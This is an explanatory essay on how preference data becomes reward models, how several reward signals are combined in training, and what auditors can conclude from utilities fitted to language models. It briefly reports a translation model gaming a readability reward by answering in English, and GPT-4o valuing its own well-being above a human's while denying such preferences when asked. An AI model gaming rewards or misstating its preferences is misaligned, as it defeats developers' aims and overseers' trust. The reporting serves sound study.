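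If the minority's gap were −1,000, the joke would still win 51 per cent of the time, because the minority cannot reject it more than 100 per cent of the time. Thus two populations with very different average utilities can produce almost the same data. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that no method can, in general, recover the average utility from such comparisons.

They also find that people who feel strongly and choose consistently have almost no influence on the fitted reward. This result assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that the differences in features between responses follow a normal distribution. The fitted reward then points in the direction of a weighted average of people's utilities, where each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. For a single pair of responses, that variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability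 of choosing the first response. It is about 0.20 when the utilities of the two responses differ by 1, and 0.00005 when they differ by 10.

But the average utility that Aouad and colleagues want to recover also depends on a common unit. Their model supplies one by assuming that everyone's choices contain the same amount of noise. If some annotators are more careful than others, the average will give them too much weight. Xing's experiment with bars suggests that such differences can be large.

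### The sign estimator

The sign estimator simplifies the usual training objective by choosing the reward that agrees with as many individual votes as possible, without also fitting how often each response wins. Aouad and colleagues prove that this objective ranks responses by average utility if individual utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average, because a response then wins a majority of choices exactly when its average utility is higher. The method recovers only this ranking or, when utilities are weighted sums of features, the average weights up to a positive factor.

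The sign estimator relies heavily on the symmetry assumption. This assumption fails in the joke example, where a large group is mildly in favour and a small group is strongly against. The joke wins 51 per cent of the votes, so the sign estimator would also rank it higher.

Aouad and colleagues tested the method without assuming symmetry, using 200 simulated people, each based on a real American's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each person was to prefer one answer to another, for 43,834 pairs of answers. The researchers fitted a utility function to each person and treated the average of these functions as the truth. They then generated individual choices and tried to recover that average from them.

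Ordinary fitting gave a reward whose direction was 63 degrees away from the true average, and the sign estimator reduced this to 41 degrees. The share of pairs that the reward ranked differently from the true average fell from about 12 to 8 per cent. The sign estimator doesn't need to know who made which choice, yet it also did better than a method that sorts annotators into two, three or five groups and fits a reward to each. These are useful gains for a small change to the training code, but an error of 41 degrees is still large. The simulated people also came from a single language model, so they may be more alike than real annotators, or differ from them in other ways.

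### When no single reward fits

Sometimes a population's pooled choices don't fit any reward function. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with a cycle like the one that can leave majority voting without a winner. Two thirds of choices favour response 1 over response 2, two thirds favour 2 over 3, and two thirds favour 3 over 1. To match these figures, each response's score would have to exceed the next one's by ln 2, or about 0.69. The three differences would then add up to 2.08, but score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. The best-fitting reward model gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50 per cent for every pair.

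A model that couldn't tell the three responses apart would make the same prediction. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. The first occurs because the model's internal features are identical for different responses. The second occurs because no set of scores fits the preferences among the responses that the features do distinguish. More detailed features reduce the first part but can increase the second, because the model can then distinguish responses whose preferences form a cycle. In the example, adding features only moves the error from the first part to the second.

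Dong and colleagues conclude that the most detailed features aren't always best. In their experiments on simulated data and three datasets of real preferences, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. If a model can assign any scores, extra features never worsen its best possible fit, because it could give them no weight. But the theorem limits which scores the model can assign, and a real training run may not find the best ones. Splitting the error still helps developers diagnose a reward model that fits its annotators' choices badly. They can't assume that a larger model would fix the problem, since some of the error may come from disagreements that no single score can represent.

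## What happens when several reward signals are summed in training?

When developers add several reward signals together, each weight is an exchange rate between the signals' units. The weight means nothing until somebody says what those units are. Suppose each answer from a language model gets a correctness score c and a format score f, both from 0 to 1, and training maximises

c + 0.3f

Suppose a reward adds a correctness score of 0 or 1 to 0.3 times a format score between 0 and 1. A correct answer with the worst formatting scores 1, and a wrong answer with perfect formatting scores 0.3. If an engineer starts recording format as a percentage without changing the weight, the wrong answer scores 30 and ranks above the correct one, even though nobody decided that format matters more than correctness. To keep the original trade-off, the engineer must also divide the weight by 100.

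Like Ann's and Bilal's utilities, the signals don't need a common zero. A developer can choose how much correctness counts relative to format, but has to know the units of each to choose well. In one common set-up for tool calling, where a model learns to call outside software, correctness is scored from −3 to 3 and format is scored either 0 or 1. With equal weights, going from the worst possible call to the best adds six times as much reward as fixing the format.

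When reward signals are summed in training, each signal's influence depends on how much it varies among the responses the model writes. *MO-GRPO* studies GRPO, which gives each response an advantage, a score relative to other responses to the same prompt. If two uncorrelated signals have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first signal has almost no effect on training. *MO-GRPO* reports an experiment in which a Llama model was trained to translate English into Japanese using one score for accuracy and another for readability. Readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English, which earned a readability score of 0.99.

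### Normalising each signal first

The remedy in *MO-GRPO* is to normalise each signal separately before adding. With this change, a judge model preferred the Llama translations to the untrained model's 69 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent under GRPO. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose the same step with one addition. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and every signal scores every response.
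2. For each signal, the software subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation.
3. It multiplies the results by the weights and adds them.
4. It normalises these sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more signals doesn't make the updates larger.

Their main argument is that summing first hides differences between combinations of rewards. The table shows groups of two responses with binary rewards for correctness and format, before step 4. (Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, so their figures are smaller by a factor of √2.)

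| First response (correct, format) | Second response | Totals | Advantages if we sum first | Advantages if we normalise first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |

In the second row, one response beats the other on both rewards. GRPO gives it the same advantage as a response that wins on only one, while GDPO gives it twice that advantage.

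In groups of two, this loss comes from GRPO's division, not from the summing. Without the division, the advantages would be ±0.5 in the first and third rows and ±1 in the second. In larger groups, summing itself can hide differences between responses. Suppose one of four responses is correct but badly formatted, two are wrong but well formatted, and one is both wrong and badly formatted. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO gives the first three the same advantage. GDPO gives the correct response an advantage of 0.73 and the two well-formatted ones 0.42 each, because correctness is rarer in this group than good format.

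Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, prove the general point for continuous rewards: if we sum first, all combinations with the same total get the same advantage. But this is only a fault if the total is not what the developer wanted. Somebody who chose equal weights on purpose has already said that a correct, badly formatted answer is as good as a wrong, well-formatted one. GDPO overrules that choice. (It also doesn't separate everything that Liu and colleagues say it does. They give the example of three responses with correctness scores of 1, 1, 0 and format scores of 0, 0, 1. With equal weights, the two normalised lists are exact opposites, so they cancel, and every advantage is still 0.)

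The experimental results mostly favour GDPO. AIME is a mathematics competition, and "too long" is the share of answers over a 4,000-token limit.

| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| | Correct format | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
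| | Too long | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Too long | 2.1% | 0.2% |

On some easier mathematics tests, GRPO was slightly more accurate than GDPO. On coding tasks with two rewards, GDPO raised pass rates by 1 to 3 points. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, pass rates were about equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs. Removing GRPO's division without normalising each signal worked badly, and the smaller tool-calling model never learned the format.

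Other developers have had mixed results. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trains an image generator on a Bradley-Terry preference score combined with a 0-or-1 checklist. Both scores improved with GDPO, whereas training on either one alone made the other worse. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons, reports four failed attempts and attributes the first to normalising five signals separately, which diluted the signal for correctness. At least one of the other attempts failed partly because it ran out of memory, so these failures are weak evidence against the method.

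### An exchange rate that moves

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that GDPO in effect weights each signal by w/σ on each prompt, where w is the developer's weight and σ is the signal's standard deviation within the group of responses. The rate at which training trades one signal against another therefore depends on how much the model's current responses vary on each signal.

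Suppose each reward is divided by its standard deviation on a prompt, and the results are summed with equal weights. On one prompt, correctness has a standard deviation of 2 and format has one of 0.5, so a point of format is worth 4 points of correctness. On another prompt, the responses are almost equally correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and format varies as before, so a point of format is worth only 0.2 points of correctness. The exchange rate has changed by a factor of 20, though the developer's values haven't changed. Equalising the variance of people's utilities has the same defect.

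Olaleye and colleagues point out that the effect is small with binary rewards and groups of four, because the standard deviation is always 0.50 or 0.58 when it isn't zero. In groups of 16 it can range from 0.25 to 0.52. The effect is more serious with continuous scores. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which differences of 0.05, probably noise, on a signal the model has nearly mastered become advantages as large as 1.41.

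Changing the weights may not help much either. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on answer length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers barely moved. They attribute this to a difference in difficulty, since a model can write briefly more easily than it can answer correctly. The model may also have been able to meet the length limit while giving up so little correctness that any weight in this range led to the same behaviour. Rewarding short answers only if they were correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised the 7B model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.

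### Adjusting the weights during training

Several later methods adjust the weights as training proceeds. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, multiply each signal's weight by its standard deviation within the group. This undoes the normalisation:

wσ × (r − mean)/σ = w(r − mean)

The method then divides the total by one number for the whole group, which restores the developer's original exchange rate within each prompt. In their mathematics tests on a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 42.2 per cent with DVAO, 39.0 per cent with ordinary summing and 13.4 per cent with GDPO. But normalising each signal without the final batch step gave 38.8 per cent, so separate normalisation can't be the whole cause of GDPO's collapse. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, saw no such collapse when they compared the two methods on tool calling. GDPO scored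 50.4 per cent against 48.6 on the smaller model, and 53.7 against 54.2 on the larger.

He et al. weight each signal by its standard deviation divided by its mean. This ratio is independent of the signal's unit but changes if the zero moves. If half the responses pass a format check scored 0 or 1, the ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1. If we score the same check 1 or 2, it is 0.5/1.5 = 0.33. The method therefore needs a ratio scale, which has a meaningful zero, and He et al. concede that a learned reward model with no known minimum doesn't supply one. Adding their weighting to GDPO raised tool-calling accuracy by 0.2 points on one model and 1.0 on another.

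*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes lowering a signal's weight as its average approaches the top of its range, which requires both ends of the range to be meaningful. Suppose a response has an advantage of +1.2 on format and −1 on correctness, which add up to +0.2. If the model has achieved 90 per cent of the possible format reward and 50 per cent of the possible correctness reward, the simplest version of the rule gives 0.1 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.38, so training discourages a response that the unweighted sum would have encouraged. In mathematics, the method beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons, though each setting had only one training run.

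Zheng and colleagues instead raise the weight of signals that seldom vary within a group. If format scores differ in 64 per cent of groups and length scores in 16 per cent, length gets a weight of √(64/16) = 2. Their models learned the tool-calling format in 14 or 15 steps, compared with 19 for GDPO, but final accuracy was much the same. When a model has nearly mastered a signal, few groups contain a failure, so this rule can raise the signal's weight when the other two rules lower it.

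Summing can also count the same thing twice. If the rewards for format and correctness rise and fall together, the sum counts their shared part twice. Olaleye and colleagues remove this overlap before applying the weights, but doing so can make a weight negative. With weights of 1 and 0.3, the smaller weight becomes negative once the correlation exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics run where the two rewards were nearly identical, the model learned to avoid the required format, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. They acknowledge that if the weights are meant for the raw rewards, the overlap does not need to be removed.

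All of these rules use statistics of the model's current responses, which don't indicate how much anyone values format. This omission does little harm if the model can eventually satisfy every signal, because the weights then mainly affect how fast it learns. If the signals conflict, the rules can also change the final result of training.

### Good in every respect

Rewarding short answers only when they are correct is a way of asking for both properties at once. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, had already found a general way to do this with Bradley-Terry scores. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is

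P(good) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r − r_ref])

where r is the response's score and r_ref is the reference response's. This function is called the sigmoid. Their aim is a model that gives each response with probability proportional to π_ref × P(good), which favours responses likely to be good. Training with a penalty for change leads to π_ref × exp(reward/β), so with β = 1 the reward should be log P(good).

When training rewards several properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, the aim is a response that is good in every respect. If the judgments are independent, the probability that a response meets this aim is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the separate logarithms, so the transformed scores can be added. The table gives Wang and colleagues' example, with raw scores measured relative to the references.

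| Response | Chance that it is helpful | Chance that it is harmless | Sum of raw scores | Chance that it is both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Lopsided | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

The responses' raw scores add up to the same total, because one response's very high harmlessness score makes up for its low helpfulness score. Training on the transformed scores favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

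This method still has an exchange rate, but the rate depends on the response and not on the rest of the batch. A small increase in a raw score raises log P(good) by that increase times 1 − P(good). For the lopsided response, a small increase in helpfulness is worth 55 times as much as an equal increase in harmlessness. Lowering the reference for one property makes that property easier to satisfy, so training concentrates on the other.

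A non-linear transformation also needs a fixed zero for each prompt, which comparisons between responses don't provide. If we apply the log-sigmoid directly to the two coding answers that scored 3 and 1, the gap between them becomes 0.26. Shifting both scores by the same amount fits the annotators' choices equally well, but if we first add 100, the gap almost disappears, and if we first subtract 10, it is about 2. Subtracting the score of a reference response solves the problem, because any shift changes that score by the same amount. The scale of the scores also matters, because doubling them would turn a 90 per cent chance into 99 per cent.

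Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small PaLM-2 model, using public data on helpfulness and harmlessness. When they trained for harmlessness alone, the reference score was that of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that"; for helpfulness alone, it was a score that about 15 per cent of the starting model's responses would exceed. On each property, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every distance from the starting model. It also reduced tricks such as turning answers into lists or telling users to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, as expected for a shift that depends only on the prompt, and using the log-sigmoid without a reference made results worse.

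The transformed sum beat the best weighted sum of raw scores on helpfulness and harmlessness together, both in training and in best-of-n selection. However, the test counted a response as a win if it was above the starting model's median on both properties, which is close to what the transformed sum rewards. A developer who would accept some harm for much more help might judge the results differently. The independence assumption can also fail. If half of people find a response helpful and half find it harmless, the formula gives a 25 per cent chance of both, but the true figure is 50 per cent if they are the same people and 0 if the two groups don't overlap.

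Later methods have similar aims. The calibrated ranks of Balashankar and colleagues also set each prompt's zero point using responses to that prompt. Zheng and colleagues describe RVPO, a 2026 method that uses a soft minimum, so that a response's lowest scores count most. Identifying the lowest score requires comparing levels between signals, just as Rawls's rule requires comparing levels between people.

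### Averaging several reward models

Developers also combine reward models that are all supposed to measure the same thing, hoping that their errors will cancel. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that when training on the average of n reward models, the expected true reward approaches the best achievable at a rate of 1/√n. Using four times as many models therefore halves the bound on the shortfall. The theorem assumes that the models' errors are independent and that each model's scores equal the true reward on average. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share, such as overrating long answers.

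Averaging reward models assumes that their scores share a unit. Suppose two models score answer A above answer B by 1, and a third scores B above A by 0.3 in the same unit. If the third model instead uses units a tenth of the size, its gap becomes 3. The average gap is then (1 + 1 − 3)/3 = −0.33, and B wins. In a common unit it is (1 + 1 − 0.3)/3 = 0.57, and A wins. The models don't need to share a zero point, even if their zero points vary by prompt, because the differences shift the average score of every answer to a prompt by the same amount.

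Reward models fitted with the same Bradley-Terry formula can still have different units, because each model's unit depends on how noisy its annotators' choices were. A model fitted to more careful annotators will produce larger reward gaps and have more influence on the average.

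## What can an auditor conclude from utilities fitted to a language model?

An auditor who fits utilities to a language model's choices can tell which outcomes the model tends to choose and, given an assumption about the noise in its answers, how far apart the utilities of those outcomes are. The fitted numbers alone cannot show that the model dislikes something, that it values one thing twice as much as another, or that it cares about something more than another model does.

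Several recent studies follow a method that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty and an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the outcomes to cancel any bias towards one letter. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they tested only some of them. After each round, they fitted utilities to the answers so far, then picked new pairs of outcomes that had similar utilities and that they had seldom tested.

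"Utility Engineering" used Thurstone's model to turn choices between outcomes into numbers. The model gives each outcome an average utility and its own amount of noise. The paper tested more than 20 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. A model that answered at random would prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, or the reverse, in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models had such cycles in less than 1 per cent. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

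Mazeika and colleagues also ran a test that bears directly on the type of scale. They asked models about gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared the utility fitted to each gamble with the average utility of its prizes. The two were closer in larger models. An auditor can fix an interval scale from the noise in a model's answers or from its choices between gambles, and the two scales need not agree. If they roughly agree, the sizes of the gaps between utilities are less likely to be an artefact of Thurstone's formula.

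Giving each outcome its own noise could have left the utilities without an interval scale. As we saw earlier, three outcomes with different amounts of noise don't determine one, because there are four unknowns (after we choose a unit and a zero) and only three choice probabilities. Five outcomes give eight unknowns and ten probabilities, so with hundreds of outcomes this ambiguity should mostly disappear, if the noise has the shape that Thurstone assumed. But ten answers measure a probability only roughly. A model that chooses A 97 per cent of the time will give ten identical answers about three times in four, and then it will look the same as one that always chooses A.

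Newer models also give coherent answers. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, asked GPT-5.1 to choose between pairs drawn from 144 classroom scenarios and collected 102,960 answers. Of the triples tested, 99.78 per cent contained no cycles, and the fitted utilities predicted 92.79 per cent of the choices. This was perhaps an easy test, since each educational principle appeared in a version that followed it, a neutral version and a version that violated it, so many choices had an obvious answer.

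### Exchange rates between lives

The most striking results in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates. For each good, such as lives saved in a particular country, the researchers fitted utilities to several quantities N and drew a curve through them:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Each good's utility curve has its own a and b. Mazeika and colleagues calculated how many lives in one country the model would trade for a life in another by finding the quantities at which the two curves give equal utility. GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own well-being above a middle-class American's. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

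These claims pass the test of meaningfulness because outcomes with equal utility still have equal utility after any strictly increasing transformation. An auditor who found that a model was indifferent between saving ten Americans and saving one Japanese person could therefore report that indifference without assuming an interval scale. The fitted curve does assume an interval scale, because a logarithmic curve would no longer be logarithmic if the utilities were cubed. The analysis excluded goods whose utilities fitted the curve badly.

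A single exchange rate can still mislead, because the rate depends on the quantity unless both goods have the same a. Suppose the utility of saving N Americans is ln N and the utility of saving M Japanese people is 1.2 ln M + ln 10. One Japanese life is then worth ten American lives, but 100 Japanese lives are worth 2,512 American lives, or about 25 American lives each.

A rate of ten to one also doesn't mean that one life has ten times the utility of the other. On a logarithmic curve, going from one life to two adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000, which is a strange way to value lives.

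### Which claims survive a change of scale?

The table shows whether some claims that an audit might contain are justified. In the second column we assume that we know only the order of the model's preferences, and in the third we assume that its utilities form an interval scale.

| Claim | Order only | Interval scale | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Prefers A to B" | meaningful | meaningful | nothing |
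| "The gap A–B is twice the gap C–D" | no | meaningful | a reason to trust the interval scale, such as agreement with choices between gambles |
| "Is indifferent between ten of X and one of Y" | meaningful | meaningful | nothing if tested directly, otherwise a well-fitting curve |
| "Values A twice as much as B" | no | no | a zero point, such as "nothing changes" |
| "Assigns negative value to A" | no | no | a zero point, but not an interval scale |
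| "Cares more about A than another model does" | no | no | a zero point for each model and a common unit |
| "Cares more about A than it did last month" | no | no | a zero point and a unit that have not changed since |

Suppose the fitted utilities of A, B, C and D are 4, 2, 1 and 0. Subtracting 5 from each gives −1, −3, −4 and −5, which represent the same preferences. The gap between A and B is still twice the gap between C and D. But A's utility is no longer twice B's, and it is now negative.

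An auditor can supply the missing zero by adding "nothing changes" to the list of outcomes. "Assigns negative value to A" then means that the model prefers "nothing changes" to A, which the auditor can test with a single forced choice. "Values A twice as much as B" means that A is twice as large an improvement over "nothing changes" as B is, so this claim also requires an interval scale.

The same problem can affect statistics that compare models. Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models have more similar utilities, as measured by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity depends on where each scale's zero is set, though not on its unit. For example, utilities of 1, 2 and 3 represent the opposite preferences from 3, 2 and 1, yet the two lists have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Shifting each list so that its average is zero changes the similarity to −1, the correct value for opposite preferences.

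Even saying that a model prefers A to B assumes that it has a preference. When the choice was close, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Averaging over both orders of the outcomes turns this tendency into a 50 per cent preference, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. They support this interpretation by showing that utilities fitted to the averaged answers predict other choices better. But, as with human annotators, a 50 per cent preference could also mean that the model has no view.

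### The unit depends on how consistent the model is

Thurstone's model expresses gaps in utility in units of the noise, so anything that makes a language model's answers more random shrinks all the gaps between its fitted utilities. An auditor can change this randomness by adjusting the sampling temperature. A language model calculates a probability for each possible answer and then picks one at random, and the temperature controls how much it favours the likelier answers. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds. A model that answers "A" rather than "B" 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 will do so 88 per cent of the time at 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap in utility has doubled from 1 to 2, although nothing inside the model has changed. At a temperature of 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so its choices reveal only the order of its utilities.

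For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Mazeika and colleagues found correlations above 0.99 between utilities fitted at different temperatures. This is good evidence that the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are stable. It isn't evidence that the unit is stable, because a correlation stays the same when we multiply one list of numbers by a positive constant. They also found strong correlations when they changed the language, wording or labels of the questions, but those correlations aren't evidence of a stable unit either.

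Further training can change the unit too. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents, which researchers commonly do to give a model a particular belief or habit. They then fitted utilities to the models' choices between 500 items and scored how decisive the preferences were, from 0 (every choice is a coin flip) to 100 (every choice is certain). The usual form of this training lowered the score from 65.3 to 33.4 for Qwen3-14B and from 84.8 to 41.6 for Llama-3.3-70B. The scores fell less, to 44.5 and 73.3, when the team trained an earlier version of each model and added the resulting changes to the finished one.

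Suppose an auditor measured utilities in units of noise before and after such training. Most of the gaps would shrink, and the auditor could report that the model cared less about animals, poverty and nearly everything else or, just as accurately, that it had become less consistent. A change in values is easier to recognise if one gap shrinks much more than the others, because a change of unit scales every gap by the same factor.

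*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) treats consistency as a separate quantity, α, like β for Boltzmann-rational agents. The higher α is, the more reliably the agent takes the option with the highest expected utility. As before, doubling every utility and halving α leaves every choice unchanged. Helzner removes this ambiguity by giving the worst consequence in the study a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1.

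This convention makes α comparable only between studies with the same consequences. Suppose an agent's utility rises linearly with money, it can win $0, $1 or $2, and α is 4. The utilities are 0, 0.5 and 1. If we add a prize of $4, the utilities of the original prizes become 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and α has to rise to 8 to explain the same choices. The agent would look twice as sensitive because of a prize that it may never have been offered alongside the others. Helzner therefore compares α only within a single design and does not use it to rank models by rationality.

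### Beliefs and utilities are harder to separate

When the probabilities of the consequences are unknown, the auditor also has to infer what the model believes. Choices depend on beliefs and utilities only through expected utility, so a higher probability can make up for a lower utility, much as in the Jeffrey-Bolker theory. Helzner tested how serious this problem is by simulating agents whose true parameters were known. The 90 per cent intervals for α contained the true value in 45 of 50 simulations, as expected. The intervals for beliefs and utilities were also well calibrated, but too wide to be informative.

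Gambles with stated probabilities barely helped in simulations, although in principle they solve half of the problem by revealing utilities without involving the agent's beliefs. Replacing half of 50 choices with such gambles narrowed the intervals for utilities by only 0.8 per cent and did not detectably improve the estimate of α. By comparison, going from 25 to 50 choices of the original kind cut the error in α by 27 per cent.

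Helzner then applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model did two tasks: choosing which insurance claims to send for investigation, and choosing between bets on urns whose contents were partly unknown. The model first wrote an assessment of each claim or bet and then chose between two, three or four of them. Helzner repeated this at five sampling temperatures, with about 300 choices at each, to see whether α would change.

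The data supported a systematic effect of temperature on α in two of the four combinations. They were inconclusive in the other two, which Helzner does not take as evidence that there was no effect. Beliefs could not be determined in any of the four, because the model of beliefs had at least 64 free parameters, while 30 claims or bets supply at most 29 independent differences in expected utility. No number of extra choices among the same claims or bets would have been enough. An auditor could therefore say how strongly a model responded to expected utility, but not whether it picked a claim because it thought the investigators would agree or because it cared more about their agreement. Even this conclusion assumes a rule of choice. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that without one, any utilities are compatible with any choices.

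### Shared items as anchors

An auditor can compare two models, or a model with people, by using items that both have judged to line up their scales. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) did this for ratings of hate speech in *Rating the Raters*. In earlier research, 11,143 people had judged 50,070 social media comments. They answered ten questions about each comment they judged, from whether its sentiment was negative to whether it called for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol put the same questions to nine models: GPT-5.4, GPT-OSS 120B, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.5.

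They used a Rasch model, a relative of the Bradley-Terry model. The log-odds that a rater gives the harsher of two neighbouring answers are

(hatefulness of the comment) − (difficulty of the question) − (threshold of the rater) − (a constant for that step)

Only differences affect the answers, so scales fitted to people and to models have unrelated zeros. Sachdeva and Boudol shifted the human scale until the question about sentiment had the same difficulty on both.

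The two scales ranked the comments similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.916. The milder questions, such as those about respect and insults, were also spaced similarly. But the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further up the models' scale, which means the models answered yes to them only for more extreme comments. A difference in units can't explain this, because it would also have stretched the gaps between the milder questions.

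One item shared by two models' utility scales fixes only the zero. Two shared items fix the zero and the unit, and a third lets us check whether the scales have the same spacing. For example, to compare how much model 1 and model 2 care about outcome A, we could use "nothing changes" and "you receive $10,000" as anchors.

| | Nothing changes | $10,000 | Outcome A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
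| Model 2 | 10 | 14 | 15 |
| Model 2, rescaled to match the anchors | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |

Model 2 has the higher raw utility for A and the larger gain over no change (5 against 3), but the rescaled utilities imply that model 1 cares more about A. This conclusion assumes that $10,000 matters equally to both models, which neither model's choices can confirm. If money matters little to model 1, rescaling will make its other utilities look large. We needed the same assumption to add Ann's utilities to Bilal's. Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself requires anchors whose value to the model has stayed the same, which is perhaps easier to believe if the training in between had nothing to do with them.

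In a second analysis, Sachdeva and Boudol held the comments and questions at their positions on the human scale and estimated each model's threshold. All nine thresholds were below that of the median person, so the models judged comments hateful more readily. This is a meaningful comparison between models and people, but a single threshold does not fully describe a model's answers. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 departed significantly from what the model's overall threshold predicted. Asking the questions in reverse order also significantly raised the thresholds of four models. For GPT-OSS 120B, it cut the odds of the harsher answer by almost half.

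### Changing the rating scale changes the answers

A model's ratings depend on the numbers that the auditor offers, although asking for ratings instead of choices seems to avoid having to infer gaps from noise. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models rate the political leaning, sentiment or toxicity of 11,700 texts on 16 scales. The models were GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed either whole numbers only or any number in the range, and came with or without negative numbers.

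The researchers converted every rating to a number between 0 and 1 and compared scales that differed in one respect. Changing the scale in this way moved a rating by about 0.1 on average. When they divided the range into low, middle and high, the change also moved roughly a fifth of the texts to a different category. Detailed instructions about what to look for made almost no difference.

Rounding explains part of this, since a model that can answer only 1, 2 or 3 cannot express a rating of 0.3, but it doesn't explain the effect of negative numbers. Going from a scale of 0 to 10 to a scale of −5 to 5 just subtracts 5, which is an admissible transformation of any interval scale, yet it moved ratings by 0.085 on average. Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs. The effect was largest for toxicity. Jo and colleagues suggest that models took 0 to mean "not toxic" on both scales, although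 0 was meant to be the midpoint of the second. Subtracting 5 from the labels before the model answers can therefore change what the question means, unlike subtracting 5 from finished ratings.

### Do the utilities predict anything else the model does?

A model's choices can yield a well-defined utility scale that has little to do with how the model behaves in other situations. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

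The researchers first fitted utilities to each model's choices between outcomes of four kinds: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals, and adopting various policies. The preferences were coherent, and the utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For every task, each model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without knowing which outcome each would fund.

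| What differed between the two prompts | Entry that the judges compared | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high or low | high-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| An added appeal to make a strong effort | with the appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "world-class" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome or none | harmful outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95 per cent interval from 48.7 to 53.6. The second shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it. Wider gaps in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote an essay. The prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with no stated outcome.

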